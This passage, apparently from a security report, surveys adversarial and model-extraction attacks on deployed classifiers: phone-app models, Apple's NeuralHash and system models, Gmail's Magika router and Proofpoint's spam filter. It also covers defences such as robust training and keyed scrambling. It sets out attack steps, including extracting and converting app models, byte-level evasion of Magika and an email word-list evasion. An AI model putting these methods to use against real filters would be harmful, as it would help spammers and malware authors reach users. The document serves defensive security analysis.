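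These figures probably overstate the protection against a determined thief, because every surrogate had ordinary training. A thief who learned of the defence could train a robust surrogate instead. Doing so greatly weakened the defence in Mądry and colleagues' test, and often made it counterproductive in the test by Richards and colleagues.

The defensive training was also fairly light. Only 20% of the training images were adversarial, and most methods used examples prepared in advance instead of generating new ones against the current model at every step. This may explain why eight of the nine methods changed performance on unaltered images by less than 0.2% on average. A company that used full robust training should expect more protection but also a larger loss of accuracy.

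### What intruders do with their access

The known intrusions offer little evidence that thieves use stolen models or data in this way. MITRE's catalogue includes attacks on computers running Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines. Anyone who could reach an unprotected Ray system could run programs on it. Researchers found several organisations' production work, passwords and keys on exposed systems, along with signs that intruders had set up remote control. The intruders could have copied models and data, but the researchers found evidence that they used the systems to mine cryptocurrency. This fits Raff and colleagues' argument that attackers with this much access have easier ways to profit.

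A recent case resembles Clearview's more closely. The OECD's *ClarityCheck AI-Powered Face Search Service Exposes 9 Million Biometric Images* (August 2026) described how ClarityCheck, an American face-search company, had left a database of more than 9 million face images open to the public. The cause was misconfigured cloud storage, whereas Clearview's leak began with a wrong setting on its code server. The OECD was concerned about privacy and identity theft, and its description gives no sign that anyone used the images against ClarityCheck's model.

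The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. A company that receives an adversarial example cannot easily tell whether the attacker built it with stolen data, built it with public data or found it by luck. If the attack works, the company may not notice it.

### Defences after a theft

A company can change stolen keys, as Clearview did, but it cannot take back stolen data.

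Retraining helps most if the thief has the model's parameters, because it reduces white-box access to grey-box access. The quarterly retraining that Raff and colleagues suggest is too slow in this case, because an attacker who needs a week to build an attack on the current model would still have up to 12 weeks to use it. After a known theft, the company should retrain immediately.

Retraining protects much less against a thief who has the training data. If the company reuses the same data, the thief's surrogate resembles the new model about as closely as it resembled the old one. New data reduces the overlap, but the experiments above suggest it may not reduce the number of successful attacks by much, especially if the new images are of the same kind. Also changing the architecture may help more, since it makes the stolen code out of date.

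Robust training limits what a thief can do with stolen parameters or data. Whether it is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm a successful attack does. In Mądry and colleagues' test, robust training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points, and the network misclassified 35.8% of images under attacks built on a robust copy. Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks, and attacks built from stolen data always succeed against a normal model. Leaving training costs aside, robust training is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 12 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If the attacks succeed against the normal model only 60% of the time, the threshold rises to about 32 times.

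In a police face search, an altered photo that points to an innocent person could easily do that much more harm than a search that finds nobody. But police officers choose which photos to upload, so far fewer than 1% of those photos may be attacks, which would raise both thresholds.

Raff and colleagues also recommend keeping an archive of trusted, labelled data on computers with no network connection, separate from the working copy. This keeps the archive out of an intruder's reach and lets the company restore clean data if someone has tampered with the working copy. The archive has to be in place before the theft, and it doesn't protect data that a thief already has.

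The company can hide a mark in the working copy, for instance by altering some images so that any model trained on them gives a predetermined answer to a particular pattern. If a competitor later sells a suspiciously similar service, the company can submit the pattern and check for that answer. This may expose a thief who wants to sell a product, but it is unlikely to expose one who trains a surrogate in private, because the company can't query that model. The marks also have to be subtle enough to escape notice, so they probably do little to make the surrogate worse.

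The last option is for the service to reveal less in its answers. Raff and colleagues propose that the face-recognition service could have returned only "match" or "no match". That would suit a system that checks whether someone is who they claim to be, but it would defeat the purpose of Clearview's, whose users want to find out who a person is. MITRE's catalogue lists measures that a search service could adopt more easily, such as returning fewer results, giving less precise scores and limiting the number of queries. All of these measures hinder attackers who learn about a model by querying it, but a thief with a good surrogate has already done most of that learning offline and may need only a few queries to find an attack that succeeds.

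## Models shipped on phones

A company that puts a model in a phone app gives a copy to everyone who installs it, whereas Clearview lost its code by mistake. Developers accept giving out copies because the app then works without a connection, answers quickly and keeps users' photos and messages on the phone. Under Raff and colleagues' rule, every such model is a candidate for robust training. How much an attacker gains from the copy depends on whether they can read its parameters and, if so, whether they can compute gradients with them.

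### How many apps protect their models

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran the first large survey, *Mind Your Weight(s)*. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found models in 1,468. Their program searched each app for machine-learning libraries and likely model files, then measured how random the bytes in each file looked, because encrypted data looks almost perfectly random. The models in 602 of these 1,468 apps (41%) were not encrypted, so anyone could unpack the app and copy them. On Google Play, 26% of apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores.

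An app has to decrypt its model before running it. Sun and colleagues installed 82 apps on their own phones and used Frida, a free tool for modifying running programs, to copy the decrypted models from memory. They could start the machine-learning feature in only 29 of the apps, partly because many Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account. Allowing about two hours per app, they extracted models from 18 of the 29, which is 62% (the paper prints 66%). One lender's app had encrypted its models separately, packed them into a single file and encrypted that file too, but the team still extracted them.

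Companies such as SenseTime sell the same model to many developers, so the 18 extractions affected 347 apps. Adding the 602 unprotected apps brings the total to 949, or 65% of the apps with models. The real share was probably higher, since the researchers tried to extract models from only a small part of the encrypted apps.

Many of these models had security functions. Liveness detection, which checks that the camera is seeing a real person and not a photograph, appeared in 872 of the apps, and more than 100 apps used models for banking or loans. One encrypted liveness model was in 81 apps, so a leak from any of them would expose the rest. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 vendors, and five replied. Two of the five said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those two was waiting for better hardware.

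### Attacks through public relatives

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, studied what an attacker could do with model files shipped in phone apps. They searched 62,822 Android apps in image-related categories on Google Play and extracted 267 models from 101 of them. All the models were in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for running models on phones. TensorFlow Lite does not compute gradients, so the researchers could read the parameters but not run projected gradient descent on the models directly.

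Instead, they searched for public models that resembled the extracted ones. Of the 267 models, 182 were identical copies from a Google toolkit. Of the other 85, 43 had a structure more than 80% similar to a model on TensorFlow Hub, a public library. Developers often fine-tune such a model, keeping most of a network that someone else trained and adjusting it for a new task.

Huang and colleagues attacked ten fine-tuned models, using the most similar public model as the surrogate for each. They tried 11 kinds of attack on ten images per model, and counted an attack as successful only if two researchers could not see that the image had changed. On average, 23% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 7% when they picked the surrogate at random. Success rates ranged from 4% for a model that detected spoiled fruit, which was about 30% similar to its public relative, to 57% for a skin-cancer model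 that was 98% similar.

These were grey-box attacks, even though the attackers had the whole model on their computer. They read the file to learn which surrogate to download. A developer who fine-tunes a popular network therefore helps attackers somewhat, even if nobody extracts the app's model.

### Why a compiled model gives no gradients

Before a model goes into an app, the developer usually compiles it into a smaller and faster form. One common saving is to store each parameter as a whole number from 0 to 255 instead of a decimal. The phone recovers an approximate parameter w from the stored number q with

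$$w = s\,(q-q_0)$$

where the scale s and the zero point q₀ are also in the file. If s is 0.02 and q₀ is 128, a stored 140 stands for 0.24. The phone may round the values passing through the network in the same way, which leaves no useful slope. The phone software also leaves out the code that works backwards from the output to the input, because an app only needs answers.

Nothing in this hides the parameters. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, built a tool called REOM that turns a compiled model back into one that can compute gradients:

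1. Translate the compiled file into ONNX, an open format for exchanging models.
2. Convert the stored whole numbers to decimals in advance, and delete the steps that did this while the model was running.
3. Replace operations made for phones with combinations of ordinary ones. Rounding to a whole number from 0 to 255, for example, becomes a division, an addition and a limit on the result, without the rounding.
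4. For an unknown operation, find the known one with the most similar name, and accept it if the outputs nearly match on 100 random inputs.
5. Translate the result into PyTorch, a standard research tool that computes gradients.

Leaving out the rounding is much like the trick that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used against defences with shattered gradients.

Zhou and colleagues tried to convert 244 models from 173,905 Android apps. Existing tools converted 16 of them, and the researchers' own tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%). The other 18 used custom or outdated operations that REOM could not match.

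They then attacked nine image models from Huang and colleagues' work and from TensorFlow Hub. For each, they computed attacks on the rebuilt model and on a fine-tuned public surrogate, then used both against the original. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that projected gradient descent caused the original model to misclassify. The size of a change is the overall distance between the original and altered images, and the averages are calculated from each model's results.

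| Largest change | Surrogate, average of nine models | Rebuilt model, average of nine | Surrogate, ImageNet model | Rebuilt model, ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 35.9% | 4.6% | 89.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 96.1% |
| 1.0 | 17.3% | 99.4% | 10.2% | 99.7% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in attack success from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. This compares the lowest surrogate figure for the ImageNet model with the highest figure for its rebuilt version, and ImageNet was the most favourable case. With changes of 0.01, success against the other eight rebuilt models ranged from 0.6% to 72%. With changes of 1.0, the rebuilt models gave at least 96% success in all nine cases, while no surrogate exceeded about 41%.

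The difference was even larger when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, as an impostor would. At the largest size, those attacks succeeded 72% to 99.9% of the time with the rebuilt models and at most 10.6% with surrogates.

These rates can go into the earlier cost model, assuming that 1% of inputs are attacks, a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, and training costs nothing. Even a robust model that no attack could fool would then justify losing only 1.7 points of accuracy against the surrogate attacks of size 1.0, but about 10 points against attacks computed on the rebuilt models. A developer who tests a shipped model only with surrogates could therefore wrongly conclude that robust training is not worth the lost accuracy.

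### iPhone apps

Apple's app store makes it harder to collect apps in bulk, and Apple's model format, Core ML, is not open source. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, gathered 2,907 iPhone apps and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. The sample overstates how common models are, because the researchers sought out apps likely to contain them. Of the 2,312 top free apps in the sample, 190 (about 8%) had models.

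Hu and colleagues found that Core ML was the most common format, accounting for 37% of the models whose format they identified. They treated Core ML models as grey-box, reasoning that outsiders could see their structure but not their parameters. They got around this by using the Android version of the same app. In 62 cases, the iPhone app contained a Core ML conversion of a model that the Android app stored in readable form. An attacker could rebuild the Android model, compute adversarial examples on it and use them against the iPhone version.

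They tested this on ten models from apps including PayPal, HP Smart and two bird guides. Averaged over ten kinds of attack, 72% of the adversarial examples fooled the Android models and 70% fooled the iPhone ones (the paper's introduction gives 75%). Huang and colleagues' method, which attacks through a related public model, had a 34% success rate on the eight models where it could be used. The test used few images per model, so the difference between 70% and 72% means little, but both are far above 34%.

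Only about a tenth of the Core ML models had such an Android counterpart. Still, encrypting a model on one platform does little to protect it if the company leaves it readable on the other.

### NeuralHash

People have also extracted Apple's own models from its operating system. In August 2021, the company announced a plan to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud. The plan relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that reduces a picture to a 96-bit string called a hash. The hash was supposed to stay the same after ordinary edits such as resizing, but differ between different pictures.

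Later that month, a developer found the network in an existing version of iOS, converted it to ONNX and published the method. Within a day, others had made an unrelated image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog.

Lukas Struppek and colleagues then studied the extracted network systematically. Using its gradients, they could change a picture's hash by altering the picture slightly, which would let an abuser hide an image. They could also give a harmless picture the same hash as a picture they chose, which could place an innocent person under suspicion. Some simple edits, such as cropping or mirroring, changed the hash without any use of gradients. The hash also revealed something about what kind of picture it came from.

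Apple replied that the extracted network was not the final version and pointed to other safeguards. An account would need about 30 matches before anyone at Apple could look at the images, and a second hash on Apple's servers, which attackers did not have, would check the matches. The second hash would make it harder to frame someone, but it would not help catch an image that had evaded the first. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Critics had objected mainly on grounds of privacy and surveillance, so the attacks were at most part of the reason.

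### Apple's system models in 2026

Apple now ships hundreds of models in its operating systems. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined how many of these models outsiders could read. They collected 1,137 Core ML files and bundles from six system images and two devices, counting copies on different platforms separately. They could read the parameters in 368 of these. They also converted 155 compiled models into a form that ordinary desktop tools can run.

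Core ML therefore does not hide parameters by itself, as Hu and colleagues had assumed. App developers may encrypt their own models, which the 2026 study did not examine.

Agyemang and colleagues then altered the inputs of models at 221 locations, again including copies, and recorded how often the output changed. They used a fixed list of alterations and computed no gradients. Some of the worst results were:

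| Model | Alteration | Outputs that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message filter, Indian English | Invisible characters between the letters | 13 of 20 |
| Text-message filter, US English | Invisible characters between the letters | 14 of 20 |
| Second-stage message filter, Indian English | Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic look-alikes | 50% |
| Income-category model | Half of the input values removed | 67% |
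| Musical pitch detector | Extreme input values | 100% |
| Unidentified model | All inputs set to zero, or all to one | 100% |

The 100% results are the least informative. Setting every input to zero removes whatever the model was supposed to examine, so a different answer doesn't indicate a weakness. The text-message results are more worrying, because anyone can send a message, and one with invisible characters looks normal to the reader. But these results are based on only 20 messages. For the US English filter, the researchers also had to invent a substitute for the missing software that turns text into numbers, so the filter's real rate may be quite different.

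A fraudster may not need invisible characters, because the filters labelled eight or nine out of ten unaltered, hand-written phishing messages as "transactional", the category for messages such as receipts and delivery notices. Robust training would not fix this, because the filters were built to catch advertising. Agyemang and colleagues suggest deleting invisible characters and converting look-alike letters before a message reaches the model. They did not test this, but it is the sort of fix a red team would propose, and it would take far less work than retraining.

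The researchers reported three problems to Apple: a model that crashed any app that loaded it, and two leaks of internal names. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because none crossed a security boundary, and the researchers agreed. Apple's reply does not cover the message-filter results or the lack of checks on whether someone had altered a model's parameters, because the researchers did not report them.

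In April 2026, researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind a large security conference, reported an attack on Apple's on-device language model that succeeded in 76 of 100 trials. Apple patched the weakness in iOS 26.4. The researchers say that users cannot read the model's plain parameters, so the result is evidence that the model could be fooled, but not that attackers had white-box access to it.

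### Encryption and secure hardware

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), the most recent overview of the field, covers 17 studies of attacks on models in phones and other small devices and 44 studies of defences. About half of the defence studies are about preventing model theft, and none addresses adversarial examples, although six of the attack studies do. Researchers have mostly tried to keep attackers from getting the model and have done little to make it harder to fool once attackers have it.

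Encryption stops people who only unpack the app, but Sun and colleagues showed that someone who runs the app on a phone they control can get around it. It still has some value, since they failed to extract 11 of the 29 models they got running, although their method was deliberately simple.

Developers can also make the file harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues suggest splitting a model into several files or giving its operations random names, though this makes the app slower or uses more memory. REOM failed in 18 cases because of custom operations, but an attacker targeting one particular app could work out by hand what those operations do.

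Secure hardware is stronger in principle. Many phones have a protected area of the processor whose memory the rest of the phone cannot read, and a model that runs entirely inside it never appears in ordinary memory. But this area has limited computing power and cannot easily use the graphics processor. In Sun and colleagues' survey, 54% of the apps with models relied on the graphics processor. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that recovered the architecture of networks from how long each operation took on a phone's graphics processor. The attack was 97.2% accurate even when the operations had misleading names.

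Even if the model were kept perfectly secret, an attacker would still have black-box access, and on their own phone they can submit as many inputs as they like without the company noticing. The overview lists a 2023 black-box attack, GenDroid, with a success rate of 99.12% using 77 queries. Secure hardware therefore protects well against a competitor who wants to copy the model, but much less well against someone who wants to fool it.

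### Updates and servers

Frequent updates help less on a phone than on a server, because each update also delivers the new version to the attacker. If extraction takes a few hours and REOM automates the conversion, a monthly update gives little protection.

Old attacks may also keep working after an update. In Hu and colleagues' test, one of the bird guides had version 17 of its model on Android and version 18 on the iPhone. Adversarial examples built on version 17 fooled version 17 in 78% of cases and version 18 in 76%. This is a single model and the two versions may have been very similar, but a developer should test old adversarial examples on each new version before counting the update as a defence.

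Moving the decision to a server, as Microsoft does for much of Defender, puts the parameters out of reach but gives up the advantages that led developers to put the model on the phone. In 2020, developers were doing almost the opposite of what would have been best for security. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that used models on the servers of three large providers, mostly for speech and for reading text in images. None of these uses was critical to security, while the liveness and face checks ran on the phones.

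A company can also run some checks on the phone and others on a server. A lender's app could check on the phone that a selfie is sharp and well lit, then send it to a server for the liveness check that decides whether to grant the loan. The user would have to upload the picture, but lenders usually need it anyway.

### Whose phone it is

Raff and colleagues' rule treats all shipped models alike, but it matters whether the attacker is trying to fool the model on their own phone or on someone else's.

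A fraudster who wants to pass a liveness check that runs entirely on their own phone could compute an adversarial example, but they could also modify the app so that it always reports a live person. Robust training does not prevent that modification. Agyemang and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on a test device whose built-in protections they had bypassed. They changed 16 bytes of one model's parameters, which reversed its output on seven of eight test inputs. The remedy is to have a server make or verify the decision.

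A spammer, by contrast, can extract the message filter from their own phone and refine a message against it in private, but they cannot modify the filter on the recipient's phone, so the message itself has to fool the model. The same is true of a harmful image sent to a child's phone, or a malicious app that has to get past a scanner on the victim's device, as with Cylance's extracted model. In these cases, white-box access makes the attack much easier, and a model that is harder to fool protects people. Raff and colleagues' condition would be more accurate if it applied to shipped models that examine other people's inputs.

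### Robust training on phones

None of these studies identifies a shipped phone model known to have been trained on adversarial examples. NeuralHash came closest, since Apple trained it to ignore ordinary edits, but that training did not protect it against changes computed from its gradients. The nine models that Zhou and colleagues attacked were probably not robustly trained either, since changes that the researchers describe as too small to see could cause errors on nearly every image. Developers rarely publish how they train their models, so there may be exceptions.

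Robust training would not slow the app down, because the extra computation happens before the model ships. Model size is the bigger obstacle. The iPhone models in Hu and colleagues' survey averaged 0.45 megabytes, enough for about 450,000 parameters at one byte each. The smallest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments had 6 million parameters, and larger models generally lose less accuracy when trained robustly. A developer who needs a very small model will therefore probably lose more accuracy than the image leaderboards suggest. Newer phones that can run larger models will reduce this loss.

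Developers could also start from a public network that someone else has robustly trained. About half of the distinct models that Huang and colleagues found already resembled a public one, so robust versions of a few popular networks could reach many apps. Fine-tuning might remove some of the robustness, and attackers would have the same starting network. The developer would need to run white-box attacks on the compiled model that goes into the app.

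## Gmail's file-type classifier: a published model in a production filter

Developers put models on phones because their apps need them there, but Google chose to publish Magika, a neural network that recognises file types, in February 2024. Gmail was already using the same network to help choose a malware scanner for each attachment, so attackers gained white-box access to part of Gmail's filter without stealing or reverse-engineering anything. Google later removed that access by giving Gmail a different model from the public one, an alternative to making the model itself robust.

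### How Gmail chose a scanner

A file's name may be missing or false, so a mail provider has to work out from the bytes whether an attachment is a PDF, a spreadsheet or a program. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that does this from 1,536 bytes, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end of the file. It was trained on 24 million files of 113 types. It averaged 99% on a score that penalises both missed files and false identifications, while the best older tool scored 88% on the types it recognised.

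Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, describe three stages in Gmail's check of attachments:

1. A fast scan looks for signatures, which are byte patterns typical of known malware.
2. If it finds none, Magika and some older classifiers identify the file's type and route the file to one or more specialised scanners.
3. The specialised scanner, for example one for PDFs, looks for more sophisticated malware of that type.

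The specialised scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every file, since Google processes hundreds of billions of files a week. Document scanners matter most because Gmail blocks programs, which gives attackers a reason to hide malware in documents, as the slides for the talk *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free* point out. Google's release announcement, *Magika* (2024), reports that the classifier let the company run its document scanners on 11% more files. Removing the classifier from Gmail would therefore have let more ordinary malware through.

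To get past a PDF scanner, a malware author has to do the laborious work of hiding what the file does, without being able to see how the scanner works. The router only determines the file's type, so an attacker can leave the malicious part alone and change a few of the bytes that the router reads. If the router then misidentifies the PDF, Gmail sends it to a scanner that isn't built to find PDF malware, and the quality of the PDF scanner doesn't matter.

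Fratantonio and colleagues had already warned that attackers could use the published model to compute small changes to a file, and that making the model resistant to such changes would take significant work. Gmail adopted the model anyway because it was more accurate than the alternatives on many important file types.

### The white-box attack

Nasr and colleagues, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind at the time, first sent some files through Gmail to check that its model behaved like the public one. They then adapted an attack that two of them had helped develop for language models. A byte, like a word, cannot change by a small fraction, so the attack uses the gradient only as a guide. It finds the bytes that affect the loss most, tries other values for them, keeps the most useful change and repeats.

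The researchers tested the attack on 1,130 files, ten of each type. When they ignored whether the files still worked, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of them. They then attacked seven common formats, including PDFs and Office documents, by changing only parts that do not affect what the file does, such as comments. This attack needed 13 bytes to reach a 90% success rate, and it always succeeded with more changes.

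These percentages measure how often the attack made Magika choose any wrong type, not how often malware would reach an inbox. A Word document mistaken for a spreadsheet might still go to a scanner for Office files. Gmail also had other ways to identify files, including rules based on their names, and some files never depended on Magika's answer.

The researchers tested the whole filter with one malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs had not detected. They altered it to get past Magika and the other file-type checks, then sent it between their own accounts with Gmail's permission, and Gmail delivered it. The alterations might stop some recipients' computers from recognising how to open the file, though it opened normally on a version of Linux. The test shows that the attack can work, but one delivery is too few to estimate a success rate.

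Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Nobody compares a malicious file with its original, and an attacker can usually find room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start of a common binary file. The count is mainly useful for comparing defences.

### Making the private model different

Next, the researchers supposed that Gmail ran a private model and left the original public. They call the attacker here "black-box", but the attacker knows the training method and has similar data, which amounts to grey-box access. The researchers tried several ways of making the two models differ.

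The simplest defense was to retrain the same network from a new random seed. Attacks computed on one surrogate then succeeded only 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes. But an attacker can train several surrogates and look for changes that fool all of them at once. Adding a second surrogate made the attack considerably more effective, and with more of them it became nearly as effective as a white-box attack. Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in just under seven days on a single consumer graphics card, so many attackers could train a few surrogates.

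Changing the network's architecture, in this case the number and size of its layers, made attacks from a single surrogate less successful again. Attackers could regain some of that success by training surrogates with a variety of architectures.

The private model's preprocessing read its 1,536 bytes from slightly different positions in the file, which the attacker did not know. This hindered attacks from a single surrogate much more. Nasr and colleagues then trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions, which raised the success rate above 90%. An attacker could use less computation by sending test files to the service and narrowing down the positions from its answers. The positions were therefore a poor secret by the standard that Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography.

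**Unpairing.** The researchers also tried changing the public model, using a method from earlier work. After training the private model with parameters θ, the defender adjusts a copy with parameters θ′ to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta', x, y)+\lambda\, C(x,y,\theta,\theta')$$

The first term is the usual loss on a file x of type y, which keeps the public model accurate. C measures how closely the two models' gradients point in the same direction, and λ sets its weight. Training this way makes the public model's gradients a bad guide to the private model's. The method weakened attacks computed on the public model alone, but an attacker who knew about it could restore much of the success rate by making several unpaired copies and attacking them together.

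### Robust training for Magika

Nasr and colleagues also tested robust training by training a private model on a mixture of ordinary files and files with up to 5, 10 or 15 adversarial byte changes. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% when the altered training files had up to 10 changes, and to below 90% when they had up to 15. The model resisted attacks of the size it had trained on, but larger ones succeeded nearly every time. The researchers did not pursue robust training further, partly because an attacker could train surrogates in the same way.

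This was a weak version of robust training. The researchers computed the adversarial examples on the public model instead of the one in training, so the training did not target the private model's own weaknesses as they appeared. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about how well a full version would work for file types.

Losing two points of accuracy is still a serious obstacle. Suppose that one attachment in a million is an attack, that attacks always fool the normal model, and that the robust model fully resists them. Under Raff and colleagues' formula, the two-point loss is then worthwhile only if a successful attack does about 20,000 times as much harm as an ordinary misclassification. That ratio is possible for a router, because most misclassified files are harmless wherever they are sent. But a defender would prefer a method that loses less accuracy.

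### The secret key

The defence that Google deployed scrambles the bytes before the model reads them. It borrows from AES, a standard method of encryption, which scrambles data in repeated rounds under the control of a secret key. The production system works as follows:

1. Select the 1,536 bytes as before and divide them into 96 blocks of 16.
2. Put each block through one round of AES with the secret key.
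3. Give the scrambled bytes to a network that learned to recognise file types from bytes scrambled with the same key.

The network can still do this because identical blocks always produce the same output. For example, a PDF's opening bytes turn into a different pattern, but that pattern is the same from file to file. When the researchers tried a version in which each block affects the next, accuracy fell.

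They stopped at one round for a similar reason. Standard AES uses at least ten rounds, and a change to one byte affects four bytes of its block after one round and all 16 after two. More scrambling makes the input harder for an attacker to control, but it also hides the patterns that the network needs, and accuracy dropped significantly as the researchers added rounds. With a single round, the model was still useful, and the scrambling added less than a microsecond per file.

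A surrogate trained with another key learns different patterns, so a change that misleads the surrogate has a largely unrelated effect on the production model. To test this, the researchers trained 512 surrogates with different keys and seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Changing 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

Some of these successes may not have depended on the surrogates. The model also makes mistakes when someone changes many bytes at random, and an attacker who can make 1,000 changes need not stop at 50. But the defence does stop the attacker from testing files in private, since they now have to send each one through Gmail.

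### What happens if the secret leaks

Google has to keep the key and the production network's parameters secret, but the method can be public. Nasr and colleagues released its code, and their tests assumed that the attacker knew how the defence worked.

If only the key leaked, an attacker could train surrogates with it. The defence would then be little better than a new random seed, which several surrogates overcame. The researchers did not test this case.

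If both leaked, the attacker would have white-box access again, and Nasr and colleagues accept that an attack could succeed. The scrambling step has no useful gradient, so it would interfere with gradient attacks, but an attacker could search for changes by trial and error instead. The network was not trained to resist such changes.

The main objection to relying on secrecy is that a secret gives no protection after an intruder has copied the model, as Microsoft's red team did in the Azure exercise, whereas robust training can still give some. The objection is weaker for Gmail's classifier than for most models, because once Google changes the key, the stolen model is just another surrogate with the wrong key, and having 512 such surrogates did not help attackers much.

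Replacing the key takes longer than replacing a password because the network has to learn the new patterns. At the speed of the original training run, that would take about a week on one graphics card, though Google could use many more. Google would first have to notice the theft.

An attacker might also try to work out the key from the system's responses instead of stealing it. One round of AES is far weaker than the full cipher, and Nasr and colleagues report trying to recover the hidden byte positions this way, but not the key. Gmail's responses may reveal too little, since a sender does not see what type Magika assigned to a file. But this is still the most obvious gap in the tests, and an independent red team should start there.

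### The weakest link

Nasr and colleagues consider a defence good enough if it makes a component so hard to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. An attacker who finds the router too difficult will try to get past the scanners instead, and further work on the router will then protect nobody. They do not claim to have solved the problem of adversarial examples.

Whether the router has passed this test depends on what the other routes cost. According to *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, criminals could pay $400 to $5,000 for a kit for making malicious documents that evade antivirus software. Training 512 surrogates in full would take almost ten years on one consumer graphics card and cost about $25,000, assuming a price of 30 cents an hour. This is much more than a kit costs, and the attack usually fails.

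The margin may be smaller than this suggests. Fratantonio and colleagues found that Magika was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the training data. One pass takes about five and a half hours, so training 512 surrogates for one pass each would cost roughly $850. They might be worse surrogates, but computing costs alone will not deter a serious attacker. The low success rate and the need to test on Gmail itself are probably stronger deterrents.

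The standard must also account for how much an attacker gains from a successful attack. Someone who can reliably misroute PDFs can reuse old malware that the PDF scanner would have caught, so a weakness in the router can be more useful than a trick that hides one particular file. If Google improves its scanners, the router may again become the weakest part of the filter, even if no one has found a new attack on it.

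Gmail could also have run additional scanners whenever Magika and the older classifiers disagreed. An attacker would then have to fool all the classifiers in the same way. The drawback is the extra scanning, since Google adopted Magika because it often corrected the older system, and the classifiers therefore probably disagree about many harmless files. Nasr and colleagues did not test this option.

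### Should Google have published the model?

Publishing Magika helped many people outside Google. Google's *Magika* repository lists VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and the malware-tracking project abuse.ch among the tool's users. Outside developers had sent more than 100 bug reports and proposed changes by the time Fratantonio and colleagues wrote their paper. Other researchers can also measure their work against Magika, as *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) does with a classifier designed specifically for text files.

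Nasr and colleagues add that publication lets security researchers study a real system and develop better defences. That is true in general, but their study is weak evidence for it. They worked for Google and got their test files from Magika's developers, so they could have run the same attacks on a private model.

The harm came mainly from using the same parameters in public and in Gmail. Google could have published one version and deployed another from the beginning, with no loss to users of the public version. The tests showed that a new seed alone would have been too weak a defense, but the key would have removed most of the advantage that attackers gained from the release.

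The key protects Gmail but not people who run the public version. VirusTotal, for example, can use Magika's output to choose which files to send to a language model for more expensive analysis, so an attacker might avoid that analysis by misleading the public network. Later releases do not appear to have changed this. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes support for more than 200 file types and a faster program, but no protection against adversarial examples. The changes listed in Google's *Releases* up to February 2026 are routine maintenance, and Google's *Magika Python Package* reached version 1.0.3 in May 2026.

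A company that filters files with Magika could copy Gmail's defence by training a private version with its own key. Google has not released the training data, but Fratantonio and colleagues collected it from GitHub and VirusTotal, so others can gather similar files. Until a company trains its own version, it should assume that attackers can test their files on an exact copy of its classifier.

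## Proofpoint's spam filter and other cases where red-teaming was judged enough

Unlike Google, which released its file-type classifier deliberately, the email-security company Proofpoint kept its spam model private. But its product wrote scores into the headers of the emails it checked, and in 2019 two researchers used those scores to train a copy of the model. Raff and colleagues see no need for robust training in this case, in a fraud against a Chinese tax office, or in the copying of a translation model.

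### How the researchers copied the filter

Proofpoint's spam filter put its scores for each email in a header, a line of technical information that most mail programs hide. Customers could see the scores there, and so could outsiders who wrote to an address that did not exist. Unless the customer had set the product to check addresses first, the filter scored the message and passed it to the customer's mail server, which could send it back with the scores still attached.

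Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for collecting scored emails and training a copy from them. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces MITRE's entry on the case, describes the attack:

1. Collect emails together with their scores.
2. Choose one score to imitate. The researchers picked "mlxlogscore", which ran from about 1 to 999 (higher was safer) and was related to the filter's other scores for spam and phishing.
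3. Train a neural network to predict that score from the words in an email, ignoring their order.
4. Search the copy for words that matter. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" went with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones.
5. Write malicious emails that use the good words and avoid the bad ones.

This was a transfer attack with grey-box access, since the attackers saw scores as well as answers. Once they had the word list, they could use it without further computation, much as Skylight Cyber used text from a computer game against Cylance.

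NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes the weakness, which entered the public list of software flaws in March 2020. According to PromptRiskDB, the researchers' emails got past the live system. Neither record gives a success rate.

### Proofpoint's response

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 and gave several reasons why the attack was less serious than it sounded. The copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also ran a second engine, which updated in real time and scored messages separately for each recipient. The copied engine played no part in detecting malware.

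The point about the interim score is weak, because the researchers chose that score for its relationship with the others. Frequent rule updates may not help much either. If "calculation" scores well because it is common in legitimate business email, it will probably still score well after many updates. The second engine is a better defence, since a copy trained on one engine's scores may predict another's badly, but Proofpoint did not report testing the researchers' emails on it.

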